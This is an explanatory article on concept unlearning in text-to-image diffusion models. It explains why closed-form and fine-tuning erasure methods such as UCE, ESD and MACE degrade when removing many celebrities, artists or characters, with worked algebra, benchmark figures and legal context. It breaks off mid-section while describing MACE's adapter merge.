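# Removing one concept or hundreds from a generative model: why machine unlearning gets harder with scale

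## What does it mean for an image model to forget a concept?

Concept unlearning, which some researchers call concept erasure, means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing a particular concept. A concept is anything a prompt can name and a model can depict, such as a person, an object class like dogs, an artist's style, a film character, or a kind of explicit content. Most of the work concerns text-to-image diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

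Several methods can remove one concept from an image model and leave the rest of the model reasonably intact. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the number of target concepts grows, existing methods either fail to remove them or badly degrade the model's images in general. The reason depends on how a prompt influences the image and which of the model's parameters an engineer changes to remove a concept.

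### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise from the noisy image $z_t$, the time step $t$ and the caption $c$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2 .$$

To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a decoder turns the finished code into the image.

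A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes the image model a vector for each one, called its text embedding. Each embedding also carries information from the rest of the prompt, which makes a word harder to block. In *MACE*, a paper on removing up to 100 concepts from one model, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the embedding of the marker that closes the prompt, but the model still drew a puppy.

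These embeddings steer the image in the cross-attention layers. Each such layer has a key matrix $W_k$ and a value matrix $W_v$, which turn a token's embedding $e_i$ into a key $k_i=W_k e_i$ and a value $v_i=W_v e_i$. A third matrix turns the features of the half-finished image into queries $q$. The layer then compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad o=Av,$$

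where $d$ is a scaling factor. Roughly, the keys settle which patches of the image a word affects, and the values settle what the word contributes there. Within a layer, the same two matrices process every word of every prompt. They are also where most removal methods act.

It also matters which steps an edit changes. Lu and colleagues give the example of two actors, Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. For either name, the first steps produce a vague outline that could be anybody's face. The identity emerges only after a turning point, and the remaining steps fill in the details. An edit that alters the early steps to remove Paul Walker can therefore also damage images of other Pauls.

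### Who wants concepts removed

The most visible claimants are companies that own characters. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image-generator company Midjourney. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the suit as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, and says the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" returns something close to Disney's Chewbacca. According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), the 110-page complaint has dozens of such examples, from Darth Vader to the Simpsons. The studios argue that Midjourney could have prevented these outputs by controlling its training data or its users' prompts, or by using technical protection measures. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still fighting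 over the scope of the case, and Warner Bros. had joined the plaintiffs' side.

Anyone could make a claim over portraits of themselves. A Danish proposal would use copyright law to protect people against deepfakes. IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property, calls this approach legally significant because the underlying issues are identity, privacy and reputation. Under the draft, people would report imitations through the EU's existing notice procedure, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that each notice needs a precise and substantiated explanation. These notices take down published images and do not require anyone to edit a model, but a provider that also wanted its model to forget the people who filed them would have to remove a separate concept for each person.

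Explicit content is different because a few words cover most of it. Lu and colleagues used just four target phrases: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Legal pressure is also strongest for this kind of content. An EU ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the ban extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to systems from which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safety measures in place.

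So the long lists of concepts to remove consist of people, artists and characters. For testing, Lu and colleagues assembled 200 celebrities whose faces Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws so well that a detector identifies them more than 99% of the time. They also sampled 200 names from a public database of artists whose styles the model can copy.

### Why not filter the data and retrain?

The first problem with retraining is how much computing time it takes. Lu and colleagues put the figure for Stable Diffusion at more than 150,000 hours on A100 chips, Nvidia's data-centre processors. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that thousands of people might each ask for a deletion. A provider could batch the requests, but would still have to retrain many times.

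Filtering the training data also works less well than one might expect. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion v2.1 on data filtered to exclude explicit images. When Lu and colleagues ran it on 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate pictures, an automatic nudity detector flagged 586 exposed body parts, about a fifth fewer than the 743 for the unfiltered v1.4. Fine-tuning v1.4 with a method called ESD-u, without retraining from scratch, reduced the count to 123.

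Bogen and colleagues explain why filtering training data works poorly. Generative models generalise, so they can produce things that resemble images they never trained on. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, used no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw the character because its training data included personal photographs with Mickey Mouse in them. It is also hard to decide what a filter for Spiderman should catch, such as whether it should remove pictures of people in Halloween costumes. A narrow filter would miss these pictures, while a filter broad enough to catch everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would also remove many images nobody objected to.

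The easier alternatives are to screen finished images or to steer the model away from a concept while it generates. These can work when people can use the model only through a company's interface. But anyone who has the code and weights can turn off the screening or steering, which is the main argument for changing the weights.

### Suppressing an output or removing data

"Unlearning" can mean two different tasks, and the papers do not always distinguish them. One is data unlearning, which *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev et al., 2025) defines as making a model trained on a set $X$ behave as if it had been trained from scratch on $X\setminus A$, where $A$ is the subset of images to remove. Retraining may take too much compute, but it defines the correct result, so one can judge a method that uses less compute by how closely its model matches a retrained one.

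Concept unlearning has no such reference model. It aims to stop the model from producing a certain kind of output, regardless of which training images contributed to it. Bogen and colleagues call the two aims "removal" and "suppression", and argue that achieving one does not achieve the other.

Removing a training image's influence from a model is different from suppressing a concept. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) takes the case of a person who asks for one face image to be deleted from a model's training data under the "right to be forgotten" in EU data protection law. A developer could remove every trace of that image's influence, and the model might still generate the person's face from what it learned from other photographs. A model could also generate a stranger's face when prompted with the person's name, while the deleted photograph's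 influence stayed in the weights. That would satisfy a request to suppress the concept, but probably not a law that required the data to be removed. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) notes that concept methods cannot remove one training example and leave closely related content alone, because they define the deletion by meaning.

We also can't tell from suppression alone how deeply the model has changed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that make the concept itself unlikely from methods that only steer the model away from it.

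### The usual recipe for one concept

Making an image model forget a concept requires choosing what it will draw instead. Many papers call this substitute concept the "anchor". *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the two common choices. One is a related but more general concept, such as "cat" in place of "Grumpy Cat", or "a person" in place of a named celebrity. The other is an empty prompt, so that the model draws whatever it would with no instructions.

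The training data for such a change are easy to make. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), which applies the recipe to a newer family of image models, generates pictures from a prompt that contains the substitute, then replaces the substitute with the target's name in the prompt. It fine-tunes the model on these mismatched pairs with the ordinary diffusion loss. For Grumpy Cat, this means training on pictures of ordinary cats with "Grumpy Cat" in the caption. After enough training, the model treats the two prompts alike.

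That takes care of the target. Other concepts need protection, because the same weights serve them too. Deng and colleagues write the general form of the problem as one objective with three terms:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{c\in E}\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x_t,c)-g(x_t,c)\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c\in P}\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x_t,c)-f_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t,c)\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{old}}\|_2^2 .$$

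Here $E$ is the set of target concepts, $P$ is the set of preserved concepts, and $f_\theta$ and $f_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the outputs of the edited and original models at a given step. The first term pulls the output for each target towards a reference $g$, such as the original model's output for the substitute. The second penalises any change in the output for the preserved concepts. The third keeps the new weights $\theta$ close to the original ones. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the trade-off between removal and preservation.

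Nobody can list everything a model can draw, so $P$ is always a sample. Only the third term protects whatever is missing from it. Many methods offer even less protection. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* observes that they typically start from the old weights and assume that unrelated concepts will stay unchanged.

The choice of substitute affects how much erasing a concept damages others. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) treated concepts as nodes in a graph and measured how erasing one affected the others. They concluded that a single fixed substitute, such as the empty prompt, is a poor default, and built a method that picks a suitable substitute for each target.

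Methods also differ in which weights they change and how. Some fine-tune the network step by step, some prune individual neurons, and some compute new key and value matrices directly from an equation. A popular way to fine-tune is the LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$\hat W = W + BD,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\mathrm{in}}\times r},\quad D\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\mathrm{out}}},\quad r\ll\min(d_{\mathrm{in}},d_{\mathrm{out}}).$$

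Training changes only $B$ and $D$, so that with $r=4$ a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 needs 8,000 new numbers instead of a million.

### How to tell whether it worked

Lu and colleagues set three requirements for an edited model. When a prompt names the target concept, the image should leave it out and still look natural. The target should also be absent when the prompt uses a synonym. Unrelated concepts should come out as before, even if they share a word with the target. For example, a model that no longer draws Bill Clinton should still draw Bill Murray.

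The synonym test catches failures that the first test misses. Lu and colleagues used an earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, to remove "automobile" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. A classifier recognised an automobile in under 5% of the pictures made with that word, but in 37% of those made with synonyms. Celebrities and artists rarely have agreed synonyms, so researchers mostly skip the synonym test for them.

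Researchers score the other two demands by generating many pictures and running a classifier on them. Residual accuracy is the share of target pictures in which the classifier still recognises the target, so lower is better. Retention accuracy is the share of preserved-concept pictures in which it recognises the right concept, so higher is better. The reliability of both measures depends on how accurate the classifier is.

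Either number alone is easy to max out. A model that produces nothing but grey squares has a residual accuracy of zero, and an untouched model has excellent retention. The harmonic score therefore combines them. With residual accuracy $R$ and retention accuracy $K$,

$$H=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-R}+\dfrac{1}{K}} .$$

Lu and colleagues, for example, removed 100 celebrities by training one LoRA adapter per person and merging the adapters. They report a residual accuracy of 4.31%, so the removal succeeded in 95.69% of cases. Retention accuracy was 84.56%. The harmonic mean of the removal and retention rates is $2/(1/0.9569+1/0.8456)\approx 0.898$, or a score of 89.8.

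The ordinary average of 95.69 and 84.56 is 90.1, so the harmonic mean makes little difference here. It matters when the two numbers are far apart. The unedited model has a residual accuracy of 96.48% and a retention accuracy of 93.88%. Its ordinary average would be 48.7 even though nothing has been removed, while its harmonic score is 6.8. For object classes, Lu and colleagues add a third term to the formula for success on synonyms.

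Researchers separately check whether the model can still draw unrelated things, such as a street or a bowl of fruit. They generate pictures from ordinary captions, commonly 30,000 from a photo collection called MS-COCO, and compute two more numbers. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower means closer. CLIP score uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to measure how well each picture matches its caption, and higher is better. The unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34 on this test.

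Small changes in these two numbers mean little. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can shift them in either direction, and one of their edited models had a better FID than the original, so they accept any value within a reasonable range. A collapse is easy to recognize. Alberti and colleagues tried to remove single faces from a face-generating model by gradient ascent alone, which pushes the model away from the unwanted image with no term to protect anything else. After 60 training steps, the model's FID had worsened from 30.3 to 334.3.

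## Why does removing many concepts break methods that can remove one?

All words share the same key and value matrices, so a change that hides one celebrity also alters, at least slightly, what the model draws for other words. Researchers call this side effect interference. It is often small enough to ignore when removing one celebrity, but removing fifty can cause enough interference to ruin the model.

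Interference is easiest to see in a closed-form edit, which computes the new matrices directly from an equation. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, UCE. UCE needs only the names of the concepts and computes the edit in less than a minute.

### The equation behind a one-step edit

Take a single key or value matrix with original weights $W_0$. Let $e_i$ be the text embedding of the $i$-th target, $e_i^*$ the embedding of its substitute, and $p_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th preserved concept. The edit looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

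$$\sum_i\|We_i-W_0e_i^*\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|W-W_0\|_F^2 .$$

This is the removal objective from the previous section, applied to one matrix instead of the whole model. Its three terms cover removal, preservation and the size of the weight change, and the reference for each target is now the substitute's old output. Gandikota and colleagues used "art" as the substitute for an artist's name and the empty prompt as the substitute for nudity.

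Every term is a square, so the function is shaped like a bowl and has one lowest point. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0e_i^*e_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^\top+\lambda_2W_0\Big)M^{-1},$$

$$M=\sum_i e_ie_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_j p_jp_j^\top+\lambda_2 I .$$

The large bracket pairs each embedding with its desired output, which is the substitute's output for a target and the old output for everything else. The matrix $M$ captures which directions the listed embeddings occupy, and multiplying by its inverse prevents the edit from counting a shared direction twice.

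The inverse exists only if $M$ covers every direction of the embedding space, and a short list of concepts doesn't cover them all. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial preserved vector along each axis, which amounts to the $\lambda_2 I$ term. TIME, an earlier closed-form method, relied on this term alone. The term protects all directions equally, so it gives no extra protection to concepts close to the edited one. For example, Gandikota and colleagues describe an edit that makes a model draw more female doctors but also changes how it draws teachers.

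Subtracting $W_0$ from the solution shows how the edit changes the output for any embedding $x$, listed or not:

$$(W-W_0)\,x=\sum_i W_0(e_i^*-e_i)\,\big(e_i^\top M^{-1}x\big).$$

Each target contributes a push, the difference between its substitute's output and its own. The number $e_i^\top M^{-1}x$ determines how much of that push reaches $x$. Ideally it would be 1 when $x$ is the target itself and 0 for every other concept. A nonzero value for another concept means interference. An edit with 100 targets has 100 pushes, and their effects on other concepts don't necessarily cancel.

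### An illustration with two weights

As a small made-up example, suppose the matrix has one output row, $W_0=(1,1)$, and the substitute's output is 0, so a target is removed when its output is 0. The target is $e_1=(1,0)$ and the preserved concept is $p=(0,1)$. Both start with an output of 1. With equal weights on removal and preservation and no penalty for changing the matrix, the solution is $W=(0,1)$. The target's output drops to 0 while $p$'s stays at 1, because the two embeddings are perpendicular.

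Now add a second target, $e_2=(0.6,0.8)$, whose original output is 1.4. The edit has to minimise

$$w_1^2+(0.6w_1+0.8w_2)^2+(w_2-1)^2 .$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $1.36w_1+0.48w_2=0$ and $0.48w_1+1.64w_2=1$. The best compromise is $W=(-0.24,\,0.68)$.

| Embedding | Output before | Output wanted | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ (target) | 1 | 0 | −0.24 |
| $e_2$ (target) | 1.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
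| $p$ (preserved) | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

The edit no longer fully removes or fully preserves any concept, not even $e_1$, which it removed perfectly when $e_1$ was the only target. In the formula for the change, removing $e_2$ lowers the output for $p$ by 0.56 and removing $e_1$ raises it by 0.24, which leaves a net loss of 0.32.

A better solver would not help, because two weights can satisfy only two independent conditions exactly, and here there are three. The only $W$ that fully removes both targets is $(0,0)$, which also reduces the output for $p$ to 0. Raising $\lambda_1$ far enough would keep the output for $p$ at 1, but $e_1$ would then end at −0.35 and $e_2$ at 0.59.

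### Near neighbours

An edit can go wrong even with few demands. Two demands on two weights have an exact solution whenever the embeddings point in different directions, but that solution can distort the weights badly. Suppose the edit must remove $e_1$ completely and keep the output for a neighbour $q$ that lies only 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) away. Then $q\approx(0.995,\,0.100)$, and its original output is about 1.095. Removing $e_1$ forces the first weight to 0, so the second must rise from 1 to about 11 to produce the whole output for $q$ from a component of only 0.1.

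Both listed concepts now produce exactly the requested outputs. But the output for an unlisted concept at $p=(0,1)$ has also risen from 1 to 11. Halving the angle would roughly double the weight again.

The penalty on weight changes prevents this kind of blow-up, but it leaves the target only partly erased. With $\lambda_2=0.1$ in the same example, the output for the target $e_1$ falls only by half, to 0.50, while the output for its neighbour $q$ still drops by about 40%, from 1.09 to 0.64.

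How often real concepts lie this close together depends on which ones an engineer wants to remove. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so *HOSE* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts by projection, predicts little overlap between unrelated concepts. It also warns that related concepts may share directions, so how well removing several at once works may depend on how much they overlap. Its experiments mostly remove one concept at a time, so this is mainly a prediction.

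The concepts in a list of celebrities or painters are related. Deng and colleagues look for the directions that target concepts share by stacking their embeddings into one matrix and computing its singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a set of vectors. They expect weight updates to conflict most in directions with large singular values, where several targets overlap.

### How much room is there?

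In Stable Diffusion v1.4 each text embedding has 768 numbers, so each row of a key or value matrix has 768 weights. It can meet at most 768 independent demands exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, express the remaining room as

$$\text{free directions}=d-\operatorname{rank}(P),$$

where $d$ is the embedding dimension and the columns of $P$ are the preserved embeddings. Changes confined to the free directions leave every listed concept exactly as it was. The longer and more varied the list, the fewer free directions remain.

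A concept is more than one vector in the 768-dimensional embedding space. A name usually has several tokens, and each token's embedding changes with the rest of the prompt. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed each concept in thousands of different sentences and found that its embeddings stay within a small number of directions. If each concept took four directions, 100 target celebrities and 100 preserved concepts could together need 800, more than the space has.

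However, methods do not suddenly fail at the limit of 768. Requirements to preserve concepts never conflict with one another, because the original matrix already meets all of them. Conflict arises only when some embeddings have to move and others have to stay. A model can therefore still work with far more than 768 preserved concepts, or have problems with very few targets.

Removing even a few concepts can damage others that the model is supposed to keep. Li and colleagues used UCE to remove Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob. After each edit, they used FID to compare the model's pictures of characters it was supposed to keep with the unedited model's pictures. The distance grew from 19.1 to 23.5 to 29.2 for Pikachu, and from 27.9 to 31.8 to 38.2 for Hello Kitty. Three targets are a tiny fraction of 768, but these characters have a lot in common.

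The least-squares edit can leave a preserved concept unchanged, although Li and colleagues offer a proof that it always leaves some error on the preserved concepts. In the first removal of the illustration, $p$ kept its output exactly, and adding a weight penalty would not change that. The proof wrongly uses a matrix's smallest non-zero singular value as a lower bound for every direction, when a matrix can send some directions to zero. We should still expect damage to preserved concepts when embeddings overlap.

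### What happened to UCE

UCE does well at removing single objects. Lu and colleagues tested it on the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday categories such as airplanes and cats, removing each class from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. On average, a classifier still recognised the target in 13.5% of pictures and the other nine classes in 98.5%. The harmonic score, which includes the synonym test, averaged 85.5, the highest of the six earlier methods they tested. Scores for individual classes ranged from 64.1 for airplanes to 97.7 for cats.

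Gandikota and colleagues also removed all ten classes of Imagenette, which include golf balls, parachutes and French horns, in one edit. A classifier then recognised the right class in only 4.0% of pictures, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02.

When Seo and colleagues used UCE to remove 50 celebrities, residual accuracy fell to 0.09%, which looks like near-perfect removal. But retention accuracy on 100 other celebrities also fell, from 90.86% to 1.43%, and FID rose from 14.0 to 97.1. The harmonic score was below 3.

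Artistic styles gave a similar result. When Lu and colleagues removed 100 styles with UCE, the FID rose from 14.0 to 77.7. The CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 19.2, so the pictures no longer matched ordinary captions well. Their own method removed the same styles with an FID of 12.7, so forgetting 100 styles does not have to do this much harm.

Removing painters or celebrities from a model can also spoil its picture of a street. Part of the explanation may lie in two embeddings that Li and colleagues single out. One is for the start marker that begins every prompt, and the other is for an empty prompt, which the model normally processes alongside the user's text to strengthen the text's effect. Both embeddings are the same for every picture, so an edit that changes the output for either of them changes everything the model draws.

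Li and colleagues also ran UCE on growing lists of celebrities. Retention accuracy fell from 89.7% for the unedited model to 71.2% with 10 people removed, 31.9% with 50 and 20.9% with 100. The other tests show the same trend, but Seo and colleagues measured a retention accuracy of only 1.4% with 50 celebrities removed. Such a large gap, for the same method and the same number of targets, suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

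### Does it help to preserve more concepts?

The list of preserved concepts is an obvious possible cause. Lu and colleagues note that UCE's image quality fell outside the reasonable range when it erased more than 10 celebrities "while preserving only 100". UCE's main selling point is that the engineer can choose what to keep, so it is fair to object that preserving so few is a poor way to use it.

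Gandikota and colleagues used much longer lists in their own tests. They started with 1,000 artists, removed some and preserved the rest, then generated pictures from ordinary MS-COCO captions. They also used LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look, to compare the pictures that the edited and original models made from the same prompt and starting noise.

| Artists removed | Artists preserved | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
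|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | – | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 15.1 after removing 100 artists, while Lu and colleagues measured 77.7 after removing the same number of styles. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the longer list of preserved artists may not explain the whole gap. But another of Gandikota and colleagues' experiments also suggests that preserving more artists helps. They removed 10 random artists, varied the number they preserved, and looked at artists who were on neither list. Interference with those artists nearly disappeared only when at least 500 others were preserved.

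A longer list of concepts to preserve might have prevented much of the damage at 50 celebrities and 100 styles, so those collapses do not establish UCE's limit. They do show that UCE needs to preserve many concepts even when it removes only a few. Preserving 500 artists to remove 10 takes little computing time, since $M$ stays the same size however many vectors go into it, but knowing which concepts to list is harder.

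In the table, the number of preserved artists shrinks as the number of removed artists grows, reaching zero in the last row. The table therefore doesn't show whether 500 removals would have worked with 5,000 preserved artists. The algebra gives some reason to doubt that they would. If the preserved embeddings cover all 768 directions, any change to the weights affects at least one of them, and each additional embedding adds to the penalty for changing the weights. Preserving more artists would then make removal less effective. The measures in the table can't detect this, because they come from ordinary captions and don't include the removed artists.

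An edit can change unrelated images even while FID stays flat. LPIPS rises steadily from the first row to the last, so ordinary pictures move away from the originals long before their quality drops. UCE also begins to degrade the styles of artists on neither list once it has removed more than 100 others.

Gandikota and colleagues suggest a different reason for the collapse at 500 artists, which is that a model may need a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to make images. That could partly explain a collapse at 500 or 1,000. It can't explain the collapse that Lu and colleagues saw at 100, because UCE with its longer list removed as many artists and still drew ordinary scenes well.

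### Removing concepts one after another

All of these tests used joint removal, where the engineer knows every target in advance and solves one equation for all of them. In practice, requests are likely to arrive over months, and each requires a new edit on top of the old ones. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how damage builds up during this sequential removal.

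An edit for one target embedding has a simple form, $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a given prompt triggers the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. For an unrelated embedding $x$, the squared size of the total change after $N$ edits is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i x\Big\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x^\top\beta_i)(\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j)(\beta_j^\top x).$$

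$N$ of these terms each describe a single edit. The other $N^2-N$ describe pairs of edits, so removing 100 concepts produces 9,900 pair terms. These terms are close to zero if the edits push in unrelated directions, but they add up if the edits push in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 edits moves an output unrelated to the removed concepts by 1%. The total change is about 10% if the edits' directions are unrelated and 100% if they are the same.

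Edits that remove celebrities are likely to align because they usually share a substitute. Wu and colleagues mapped every name to "person" and found that any prompt whose embedding has a component along "person" can pick up a contribution from each edit. Prompts about people are therefore most at risk, including those naming the celebrities meant to be preserved.

Wu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities one by one from Stable Diffusion v1.4. With UCE, an AI model used to identify the person in each picture recognised 70.6% of the celebrities meant to be preserved before the edits and none afterwards. Prompts for removed targets can also produce noise instead of a generic person, and in some sequential methods the removed targets can reappear.

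They tracked interference in the outputs of the value matrices over the whole sequence, comparing UCE with their own repaired closed-form edit. On ordinary captions, UCE ended with slightly less interference but produced far worse pictures. So although the equations explain why damage accumulates, the size of the change in one set of matrices does not predict how bad the pictures will look. One possible reason is that UCE, as Gandikota and colleagues designed it, also edits the key matrices, which this measurement leaves out.

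### Fine-tuning runs into the same conflict

The compromise comes from the least-squares objective, not from solving it in closed form. Gradient descent on the same objective would reach the same compromise, only more slowly. The algebra applies only loosely to methods that fine-tune the whole network, because they can adjust more weights and the network is not linear, but their results with many targets are also poor.

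Gandikota and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared UCE with three fine-tuning methods, ESD, SDD and Concept Ablation. ESD and SDD tended to damage the model when they removed artists in sequence with 1,000 training steps for each. Concept Ablation deteriorated after 1,000 steps in total. The researchers therefore used at most 1,000 training steps for the whole list. This limited the damage, but SDD and Concept Ablation became less effective at removing artists as the list grew.

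Seo and colleagues tested fine-tuning on their 50 celebrities. The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector recognised the right person. ESD-x and ESD-u are versions of ESD that change different layers, and Forget-Me-Not works on the attention layers.

| Method | Targets still recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 60.0% | 56.0% |
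| ESD-u | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% |

The FID of all three edited models stayed between 12.5 and 16, close to the original 14.0, so they could still generate ordinary scenes. But they could no longer distinguish the 50 people targeted for removal from the 100 who were supposed to be kept. Methods that removed the targets more thoroughly also removed the others more thoroughly.

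## Can each concept get its own LoRA adapter and all be merged?

One way around the conflict is to train the removals separately. MACE (Lu et al.) trains a small LoRA adapter for each target, all from the same starting model, and merges them at the end. The adapters can't interfere with each other during training, so changes to the same weights conflict only in the merge, which is a single calculation. The merged model has the same size and structure as the original.

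MACE changes only the key and value matrices. Before training any adapters, it removes traces of the target concepts from the other words in a prompt.

### Clearing the target from other words

The model could still draw the puppy without the word's own embedding because the embeddings of the end marker and the other words contained enough information about it. A method that edits only the target's own words can therefore miss part of the concept.

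MACE removes the traces with a closed-form edit. For the prompt "a photo of an airplane", with "sky" as the substitute for "airplane", the edit changes $W_k$ so that each surrounding word gets the key it would have had if the prompt had mentioned the sky instead. It changes $W_v$ in the same way. The new matrix $W'$ comes from UCE's equation without the penalty on the size of the weight change, but here $e_i$ is the embedding of a word that appears with the target, and $e_i^*$ is the embedding of the same word when it appears with the substitute. MACE doesn't edit the target's own words at this stage, because a change to "Bill Clinton" could also affect other people called Bill.

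The preserved embeddings $p_j$ come from MS-COCO captions. For celebrities and artists, Lu and colleagues add the names they want to keep. For object classes they drop the captions, which mention cats, dogs and airplanes, and penalise any change to the matrix instead.

### Training one adapter per target

The adapters remove the target itself. For each one, Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the target with the original model, and a segmentation tool called Grounded-SAM outlines the target in each picture. They add noise to the pictures, run the model on them, and read off the attention maps. The map $A^i_{t,l}$ records how strongly each patch of the image draws on token $i$ at time step $t$ in layer $l$. Training minimises

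$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_l\|A^i_{t,l}\odot M\|_F^2 ,$$

where $S$ contains the tokens of the target's name, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The patches that would have become Bill Clinton's face gradually stop drawing on the words "Bill Clinton".

Each adapter has rank 1, so it responds to one direction in the text embedding and moves the output in one direction. It trains for 50 steps. The loss has no term that protects other concepts, but an adapter this small with so little training can do only limited damage to them.

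The choice of time steps limits the damage further. Stable Diffusion numbers them from 1,000, where the image is pure noise, down to 0. Lu and colleagues draw the steps for training from the density

$$\xi(t)=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-200)\big)-\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-400)\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Most draws fall between 200 and 400. Below 100 and above 500, the density is less than 1% of its peak. Training on these late steps has little effect on the early ones, which Bill Clinton and Bill Murray have in common. Lu and colleagues expect this to matter most when many targets share names with other people, and to bring only small gains otherwise.

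### Merging the adapters

The simplest way to merge adapters is a weighted sum. With $\Delta W_i$ for the adapter of target $i$ and $q$ for the number of targets, the merged matrix is

$$\hat W=W'+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\,\Delta W_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i=1 .$$

A weighted sum with equal weights is an average, so each of 100 adapters acts at a hundredth of its strength. When Lu and colleagues merged 100 adapters by weighted sum, the model lost almost all the targets, though adapters this diluted might be expected to leave most of them intact. It also lost most of the celebrities they wanted to keep.

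A likely explanation is that adapters for similar concepts have a lot in common. Suppose each adapter consists of a shared part $C$ and an individual part $D_i$. Their average is

$$\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(C+D_i)=C+\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}D_i .$$

Averaging the adapters shrinks the part unique to each one but leaves the part they share at full strength. If the shared part suppresses famous faces in general, the merged model will suppress all of them.

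Lu and colleagues did not measure the overlap between their adapters, but two other papers found overlap between adapters. *DyME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) compared how pairs of removal adapters change cross-attention outputs. The changes pointed in much the same direction for similar concepts and were closer to perpendicular for dissimilar ones. *LILAC* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.106 between separately trained adapters for different people, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size. *LILAC*'s adapters teach a model new faces instead of removing old ones, so they are only indirect evidence about MACE.

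MACE merges its adapters differently. It records what each adapter does to prompts about its own target, then looks for one matrix $W^*$ that reproduces all of these outputs:

$$\min_{W^*}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_j\|W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\|_2^2+\lambda_2\sum_k\|W^*p_k-Wp_k\|_2^2 .$$

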